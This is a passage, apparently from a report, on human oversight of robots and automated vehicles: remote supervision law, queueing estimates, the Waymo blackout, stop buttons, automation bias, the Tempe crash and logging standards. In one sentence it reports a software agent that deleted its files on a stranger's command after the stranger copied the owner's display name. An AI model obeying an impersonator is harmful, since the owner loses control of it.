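If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must first enter a minimal-risk state, which normally means stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the remote supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She can approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would endanger people. She must also be able to deactivate the driving system at any time, and if the radio link breaks, the vehicle must again enter a minimal-risk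 state.

German law lets a remote supervisor help a vehicle continue its journey, while the wording of the EU's machinery rule mainly allows a supervisor to make a machine safe. A hospital robot that needs permission to squeeze past a bed would fit the German model better. Germany's 2022 implementing ordinance also required the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025, so German law treats supervising a vehicle and driving it remotely as different activities.

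### How many robots one person can serve

Neither the German Act nor the Machinery Regulation fixes how many robots one supervisor may have. A simple upper estimate is the fan-out, a measure that the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works without help, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it. Suppose each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. After helping one robot, the supervisor has 20 minutes before it needs her again. She can help ten others in that time, so she can supervise 11 in total.

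This works only if the requests arrive one after another at perfect intervals. Real requests bunch together. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time needed for each varies at random around 2 minutes, and one person answers them in order. Let ρ be the share of her time that she is busy. The probability that *n* robots are waiting or receiving help is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which gives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) robots. A new request has to wait until she has dealt with all of them, at 2 minutes each:

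mean wait = 2ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

The mean wait is 2 minutes at 50% load, 8 minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. Cutting a supervisor's idle time from 50% to 20% therefore quadruples the robots' mean wait.

The simple model overstates the wait for a small fleet because a robot that is already waiting can't send another request. The last column of the table accounts for this, assuming each robot needs 2 minutes of help after every 20 minutes of work on average.

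| Robots | Supervisor busy | Mean wait in the simple model at the same load | Mean wait in the finite fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 2.1 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 3.9 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 10.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 robots, the average wait for help is about twice as long as the help itself. That may be acceptable for a linen delivery, but not for a robot blocking the entrance to an operating theatre, so urgent requests should go to the front of the queue.

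Sharing supervisors helps much more than making each one work faster. If ten supervisors answered a single queue at 80% load, the mean wait would fall from 8 minutes to about 25 seconds, because someone would usually be free. This estimate assumes the robots need help independently. If a fire alarm doubled the number of requests, the ten supervisors would receive 480 an hour but could answer only 300. After an hour, 180 robots would be waiting, and the next one to ask would wait 36 minutes.

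### Waymo's fleet and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, whose remote agents work from a shared queue, reported in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Half of its agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers.

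The company refused to say how often its cars ask for help, but its published figures can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on the time its staff spend helping. If an average of 70 agents are on duty throughout the week, they work a total of 11,760 hours. Divided among 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. This fits the company's claim that nobody is driving the cars remotely. Whether a ride typically involves one long request, several short ones or none can't be determined from this average.

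On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from staff. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some late replies added to the congestion.

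City officials describe more serious consequences. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. That is half the fleet Waymo reported for all its cities two months later, so the figure may count stalls rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

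Staff also had trouble with cars that blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a US centre for internet law, points out that freeing one car may require moving another first. This is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate request. Someone has to look at the whole street, and the same would apply to four delivery robots stuck outside a hospital lift.

Waymo has responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can proceed more decisively, and by introducing a system for ranking operational problems. If the cars send fewer requests to remote operators, the queue will be shorter, but more decisions will be left to the model. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

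The ratio will matter more as the fleet grows. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars now make fewer requests per mile. That is plausible for ordinary days, but staffing based on ordinary days failed in the blackout.

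The United States has no federal standard for remote operations. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting.

### Delivery robots and home humanoids

Small delivery robots move slowly enough that remote staff can guide them in ways that fall between advising and driving. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that staff in Colombia guided Kiwibot's pavement robots in Berkeley by setting a new waypoint every five to ten seconds. Each person handled up to three robots, which steered themselves between waypoints. Starship, a larger operator, has described its robots as 99% autonomous. If that means they need a person for 1% of their working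 time, the fan-out formula gives 100 robots per person. But such percentages are hard to use unless the company specifies whether they refer to time, distance or completed trips.

Home humanoids have so far depended much more on direct remote control. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid that weighs about 30 kg and is priced at $20,000. For chores NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely, seeing the home through its cameras. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO before its launch and saw it do nothing by itself. With a person controlling it, the robot took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

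While an employee drives the robot, its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one. A company that sold 10,000 such robots and drove each for an hour a day would need more than 400 people driving at any moment, even if customers spread their sessions evenly over day and night. 1X therefore has a strong commercial reason to move from driving to advice as soon as its model allows. It can also train that model on recordings of the sessions.

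1X has said its employees can't take control of a robot without the owner's approval, and that owners can mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people in the video. Blurring protects privacy, but the remote driver still has to notice a toddler beside the robot's legs. The owner's approval doesn't cover a guest who arrives mid-session and has no way of knowing that a stranger is moving the robot's arms. The robot should signal clearly when someone is driving it, and anyone in the room should be able to end the session.

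## Who may stop a robot, and how well people do it

A guest in a home may be the first to see a robot's arm swing towards a child, but may not know where the stop button is or whether she is allowed to press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device, and divides it into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts?

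### Four questions in the hospital corridor

Anyone may press the button that stops an escalator. The steps stop at once, usually without harm, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. The hospital robot is more complicated because the visitor, the nurse and the remote supervisor would give different answers about whether they may stop it, whether they can recognise a danger, and whether stopping it would cause harm.

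| | Visitor | Nurse | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can she interrupt? | The robot's movement, if she can reach the button | The movement, and the errand she ordered | The movement, while the link works |
| May she do it? | Probably, but perhaps nobody has told her | Yes, under the hospital's rules | Yes, under her firm's contract |
| On what evidence? | The robot is about to hit someone or has trapped them | Also a wrong box, a wrong patient or an odd route | Camera images, alerts and fault reports |
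| What does she know that the others may not? | What is happening to her own body | What the ward and its patients need | How the robot normally behaves, and what other robots are doing |

The people who may stop a robot can disagree. A nurse may want to stop a robot that looks normal to the supervisor watching it on a screen. For a wheeled robot, the request to stop should prevail, because a needless halt rarely hurts anyone. Restarting the robot requires more knowledge. A visitor who has pressed the stop button can't judge whether the gripper is damaged, so after a collision the hospital should let only trained staff restart the robot.

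Letting anyone stop a machine works less well for some machines. Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a 2012 refinery fire, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. Stopping a humanoid robot can also be dangerous, if the robot may fall when it loses power. Its maker should build a stop that is safe for anyone to use, because a child beside the robot would not have time to ask an operator to stop it.

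A stop button on the robot needs no password because the person pressing it has to be there, but the robot should be able to identify anyone who sends a stop command over a network. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

### The stop button at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called emergency services roughly 18 minutes later. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them for more than twenty minutes, until a transit employee stopped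 the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

Some riders tried to help, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders who pulled at McCluskey were apparently trying to free him and didn't think to stop the machine. A visitor who sees a robot pin someone to a wall might likewise pull at the robot instead of pressing its stop button.

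The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Elevator World (2026) reports that on 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and a fellow rider pressed the stop button. The woman injured her hand. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June accident in which passers-by also stopped an escalator, and the trapped person was unhurt. Two good outcomes don't prove that the campaign worked, particularly since a widely reported death may also have prompted people to act, but telling people they may press a button takes very little effort.

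People may also stop machines without good reason. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London instead keeps the controls accessible, and its railway byelaws penalise people who use them without reasonable cause.

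London's approach is better for the hospital robot. If each needless stop lasted two minutes, 20 a day would take up only 40 minutes of robot time. The hospital should put a large button on each side of the robot, with a label saying that anyone may press it in an emergency. Perez proposes a law requiring equipment controlled by AI agents to have a marked manual stop that anyone can use without credentials. The Machinery Regulation already requires something close to this for robots, apart from its gap for travelling functions.

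### What an incident database can show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops harmful AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents. He excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were technical cut-offs that worked in real time. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the other 209. In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal or institutional power or the technology for it was missing. The coding treated missing power and missing technology as separate categories.

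| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal power missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Physical harm by an autonomous system | 2 | 22 |

The last row is the most relevant to robots, because only nine of the 51 technical gaps in the row above involved robots. Fifteen involved vehicles, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, for example ones that gave harmful medical advice.

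The "technology missing" code also needs care. It covers a security robot that struck a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. NIST's laser scanners had stopped a robot for people four years earlier, so the mall robot may have lacked an adequate detector, but the coding is wrong to treat the necessary hazard detection as not yet developed.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. The first figure is inflated because most incidents had no stop, so even two careless coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Agreement also does not guarantee a correct answer. When Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, he changed five. He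 has no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps.

The coding also seems inconsistent in places. Under its rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop, so the mall robot counts as unstopped even though the mall docked its robots within days. Yet a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car counts as stopped because Uber suspended its tests afterwards.

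A more basic limitation of the database, which Perez acknowledges, is that successful stops rarely make the news. For example, in 990 of 1,000 dangerous moments with robots, someone might press the stop button in time and nobody would report it. If the other ten reached the database, and nobody had stopped the robot in eight of them, the database would show a failure rate of 80% when the true rate was 0.8%. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about what was missing when reported harm occurred, but it can't show how often people fail to stop robots.

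### What forty sets of rules require

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or revoking a licence.

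Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of a central government agency to request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The EU Act requires makers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button or similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. None of the forty instruments fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

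The survey understates how much law applies to robots. It leaves out rules for existing activities, such as vehicle codes, and the Machinery Regulation isn't among the forty it covers. That Regulation's emergency stop rule matters more to the hospital than the AI Act's article on stop buttons, which no longer applies directly to machinery. But Perez's complaint about restarting largely applies to the Regulation too, because it doesn't specify who must check on an injured visitor before the robot restarts.

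### Why people miss what they are watching for

Authority to stop a robot is of little use to a supervisor who doesn't notice the danger. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was much duller than supervising robots, but a supervisor whose robots rarely fail is also watching for a rare event.

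People also become complacent about reliable automation, checking it less because it is usually right. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When the gauges were their only task, they missed very few failures. Supervising 11 robots is much more like handling several tasks alongside automation of constant reliability than like watching the gauges alone.

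Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this kind of over-trust with a physical robot. It guided 26 people to a meeting room, taking a visibly poor route for half of them. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot's directions towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. The sample was small, so the rate could be lower elsewhere, but one bad performance clearly didn't destroy people's trust.

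Approval requests can produce the same result. If one in 200 is wrong, a nurse who approves every request without looking will be right 99.5% of the time, so she will come to see checking as a waste of time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue". They also discuss an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, although they are expected to handle the cases it can't. A supervisor who takes over a robot's arm only twice a month will probably be clumsy at freeing it from a bed rail.

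Mitchell and colleagues write about software agents and base their argument on other people's studies, so their paper can't establish how large these effects are for robots. The argument is still plausible, because pilots have similar trouble even though they train far more than most robot supervisors will. Airlines require pilots to abort an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of cases. Most unstable approaches presumably end in a normal landing, which makes the next one seem safe too.

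After noticing an alarm, a person who has been doing something else still has to work out what is happening. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton used a driving simulator to measure how long drivers took to take over from an automated car. In ordinary traffic, the 26 drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds after the car signalled them. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The drivers knew they could take their time, so people might respond faster in an emergency, though not necessarily better. A remote supervisor could easily need longer than a driver, since she also has to find out which robot triggered the alarm and where it is.

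These experiments used clocks, simulators and a scripted guide robot. None tested people supervising robots run by today's learned models, so their numbers can't be applied directly to a hospital.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

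| Seconds before impact | How the system interpreted Herzberg | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None; speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
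| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
| 0.2 | Still a bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object as she steadily crossed the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

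They added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the system's upper limit, would have cut the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to roughly 18 mph. The lower figure is a rough estimate because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up.

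Uber relied on Vasquez to cover these gaps. According to records, a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

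An attentive driver could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. In a test at the site, a police officer in the same car saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m) away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look. The car's radar first detected Herzberg when she was 107 m away, with nothing blocking the view. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have stopped the car in about 71 m.

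Uber's choices made operators less likely to pay attention and made inattention more dangerous. Uber had previously put two people in each car. It removed the second in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made events easier to record, while other companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her many chances to learn that watching was usually unnecessary.

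A camera filmed the operators, but Uber seldom checked the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that an ordinary safety function could have done what the operator failed to do.

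The NTSB identified Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez, the operator, was the only party convicted of a crime. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

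The investigators' order of causes is defensible, because watching television was a serious breach of the operator's duties, but it is less useful for preventing crashes. Nine of the 18 operators caught using their phones had already lost their jobs, and that didn't prevent this crash.

### What improved performance, and what to take away from people

Rest breaks and short periods of manual control have improved monitoring in experiments. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who took over a monitoring task from the machine for ten minutes mid-session later detected more automation failures than those who left the task automated throughout. A supervision firm could apply both findings by rotating its staff and having each of them regularly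 drive a robot, ideally in an empty corridor.

Adding a step before people see an AI's suggestion can also help. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked about 200 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they liked these designs less. For a medicine delivery, the nurse could enter the patient's name herself before the screen showed the robot's choice. If she had to do this for every load of linen, she would soon find a way to avoid it.

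Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction, rotation and training for people who oversee software agents, but they didn't test these measures. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and monitored operators' attentiveness in real time. Uber's changes are sensible, but the crash investigation doesn't measure how much each one helped.

Better supervision can't fix a task that people are bad at by nature. Perez argues that a machine should sometimes stop itself and only then call a person, and that rules which always require human oversight can put a human at the weakest point. Uber had suppressed automatic stops because of the usual objection that they react to false alarms. After the crash, it removed the one-second delay and allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph. In Uber's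 own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

In the hospital, the scanner should therefore detect when a visitor steps in front of the robot, rather than the supervisor having to notice. People still need the stop button, because a scanner that has failed to detect the visitor may also fail to detect that she is trapped.

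## What a robot's action log records

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second because Uber's car had stored what its software detected, planned and did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) traces such recorders back to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry them. Early flight recorders stored navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Event data recorders in cars are simpler and usually keep only the few seconds around a crash. The engineering association IEEE first published a standard for them in 2004.

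The hospital robot has no pilot for investigators to interview after the collision, so its log has to cover every step between an instruction and a movement. Investigators need to know what the robot sensed, what people had told it, what the model proposed, the results of the runtime checks, what the motors did, and who intervened. A fault at any of these steps could injure the visitor in much the same way.

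### Six entries for one collision

Suppose the visitor steps out of a side door 0.8 m ahead of the hospital robot and walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The scanner detects her at once. During the robot's reaction time of 0.1 s, the gap shrinks by 0.26 m to 0.54 m. The robot then brakes at 2.5 m/s², and they collide after another 0.234 s, when the robot has slowed to 0.41 m/s. A useful log would contain at least these entries:

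| Subject | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 14:05:10.000 | Ward terminal, nurse logged in: take the blue box to the laboratory |
| Model's proposal | 14:07:32.050 | Model version 4.2: continue straight at 1.0 m/s; stated reason "corridor clear" |
| Checks | 14:07:32.051 | Rule set 12: allow unchanged; visiting hours start at 15:00 |
| Sensors | 14:07:32.100 | Front scanner: object at 0.80 m, approaching; camera software: no person detected |
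| Motors | 14:07:32.200 | Protective stop: commanded speed 0, measured speed 1.00 m/s; 0.41 m/s at contact (32.434) |
| Intervention | 14:07:33.900 | Remote stop received from the supervisor's workstation; sent at 33.750 |

The motor entry needs both the commanded and the measured speed. With only the measured speed, an investigator couldn't distinguish a brake that failed from a stop command that never came. The manufacturer may replace the model the following week, and the hospital may change its rules about visiting hours. Without the version numbers, nobody could then establish which software had allowed 1.0 m/s at seven minutes past two.

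All the entries also need a common time reference. Suppose the supervisor's stop command were logged only with the time from her workstation, whose clock was two seconds slow. The command would appear at 14:07:31.750, almost 0.7 s before the contact, and the robot would seem to have failed to respond. In fact she sent it 1.3 s after the contact, when the robot was already standing still. The log should therefore record when each remote command left the workstation and when it reached the robot, along with regular measurements of the difference between the workstation's clock and the robot's.

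The log entry for each movement should identify the check that allowed it. In the simulations by Qin and colleagues, every executed action had an admission token and a recorded outcome of "allow" or "modify", so they could confirm that none had bypassed the checks. On the hospital robot, a wheel movement without such a record might come from a laptop that a technician accidentally left connected.

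Even if nobody intervenes, the log should record the name or staff number of the supervisor assigned to the robot and whether the robot's video was on her screen. Otherwise an empty entry could mean that she saw no danger, that she was busy with another robot, or that the firm had assigned nobody.

### The draft "ethical black box"

Winfield and colleagues proposed a common log format for social robots, which they define as intelligent service robots designed to interact with people. They call the recorder an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to use such robots without one. The recorder can be software in the robot's controller or a separate program connected over a network. They published the format as draft 0.1 and asked for comments. The paper describes no trial of the format in a real investigation.

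Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder can't affect the robot's movements. This conflicts slightly with another proposed use, in which the robot answers a user who asks why it did something, because the robot would have to read its own recorder to answer.

The recorder holds three types of record. Each one starts with a label, the record's size, the date and the time, and ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents and used to detect accidental damage.

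| Record | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data: one record about the robot | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of a responsible person; recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
| Data data: one record about the stored records | Number of records; position of the next one to write; date and time of the oldest and newest | Fields the manufacturer defines |
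| Robot data: many records about operation | Time on the robot's own clock | Commanded and actual motor positions; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following and temperature readings; gyroscope and accelerometer readings; sound clips; camera images; text commands and replies; decision and reason; wifi status; fields the manufacturer defines |

The draft sensibly requires a record of the time on the robot's clock, since that clock may differ from the recorder's. But every field for what the robot sensed, decided or did is optional, so a recorder that stored only times and checksums could comply.

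The decision field combines a four-digit code with text. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left, and the record contains code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". Manufacturers or operators choose what the codes mean, so an investigator also needs their list of codes. The reason can be blank even if the robot records a decision.

The log format has no named field for human intervention, though it can hold some interventions as text. In one example, the log contains a user's typed or spoken commands "Halt" and "Run". The format has no field for who gave the command, for a press of the emergency stop, or for the start and end of a remote takeover. Manufacturers could add their own fields for these, but they would probably do so differently, which would defeat much of the purpose of a standard.

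The format also has no named field for the version of a learned model. It requires the recorder's version, but the robot's version is optional. Because there is only one meta data record, entering a new version after an update would presumably replace the old one, even though older robot data would still be in memory. If a robot's model changes often, every decision record should include the model's version.

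The draft suggests a default of recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten, which suits slow robots. At 1.0 m/s, the hospital robot travels 2 m between motor records and 10 m between images. The scanner detects the visitor only a third of a second before contact, so the whole collision could fall between two records.

When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data. One of the draft's examples has room for 400 records. At one record every two seconds, that would hold about 13 minutes of data. If the recorder kept running while nurses treated the visitor, it could erase the data from the collision before anyone thought to save it. The recorder should therefore lock the records from just before and after any contact. It also needs its own battery, so that it keeps recording if an emergency stop or a damaged cable cuts the power.

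One of the draft's examples accidentally shows why correct times matter. The "Run" command is stored between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but its time stamp is 08:40:27, the same as the earlier "Halt" command's. This is almost certainly a copying error, but in a real log it would leave an investigator unsure whether the robot had stood still for eleven seconds or not at all.

### Newer logging standards

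IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A hospital could specify a level when it buys a robot. But the standard doesn't define a common file format, so two robots at the same level could still produce logs that need different software to read.

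ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. Members voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, says the draft allows logging to start in routine operation, when automated monitoring detects something, or when a user or operator intervenes. The entries must cover errors and their severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. They also include time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

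The draft fills the largest gap in the ethical black box because it explicitly lists human intervention as a reason to log. It would also capture the hospital robot's two failed attempts to free its arm from a bed rail before it called the supervisor. However, the draft doesn't require a fixed log structure and only includes a sample in an annex. It also applies to chatbots as much as to robots, so it probably won't specify how often a robot should record its wheel positions.

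A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act. In its May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes the standard as not specific to any sector. Its contents list includes events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. The manufacturer would also have to keep reassessing which events to log, which is useful when a robot starts work in an unfamiliar building.

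Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither the international standard nor the European one was finished. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached public enquiry. For now, a hospital that wants usable logs will probably have to write the required fields into its purchase contract.

### What European law requires

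Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets two recording duties for how manufacturers design control systems. Both serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Liability law separately determines whether an injured visitor can obtain the same data.

The first duty applies to machinery in general. The control system must keep a tracing log of data about interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service. This log must remain enabled for five years after the upload.

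The Regulation doesn't define "intervention". Section 1.1.9 uses the word for someone interfering with the machine's hardware or software, and the five-year period starts with an upload. So the logging duty probably covers a technician who installs new scanner software, but not a supervisor who takes over the robot's arm. A manufacturer would still be wise to log both.

The second duty applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep these data for one year after collection. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either, so it is unclear whether the term covers a learned model that stays fixed between updates.

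Even if the recording duty covers the hospital robot, it may leave out the most important decisions, which are those of the vision-language-action model. The safety controller performs the protective stop, so a record of its software would include the scanner's detection of the visitor and the command to brake. The model performs no safety function, so the manufacturer would probably not have to record its proposal to continue at 1.0 m/s. Keeping the model out of the stop path makes the robot safer but reduces what the manufacturer has to record about the model.

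Section 1.1.9 helps with part of the version problem by requiring a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to keep this information easily accessible at all times. This information shows which safety software is installed now and, combined with the tracing log, should also allow an authority to work out which was installed on the day of the collision.

The AI Act's logging rule is broader but less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). VDE lists the purposes as detecting risks, monitoring the product after sale and letting deployers monitor its operation. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces from a distance. Their logs must identify the people who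 verified a result, and it would be just as useful for a robot's log to identify its supervisor.

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers (roughly, manufacturers) to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides differently, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

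These rules will reach machinery only through the Commission's delegated acts. The amending text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* requires those acts to reflect Article 19 of the AI Act and the section that contains Article 12. It doesn't list Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months. So if the hospital stores the robot's logs on its own server, the amended Machinery Regulation may not require the hospital to keep them. The Commission could perhaps reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to build the retention period into the robot.

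### Comparison with recorders for automated driving

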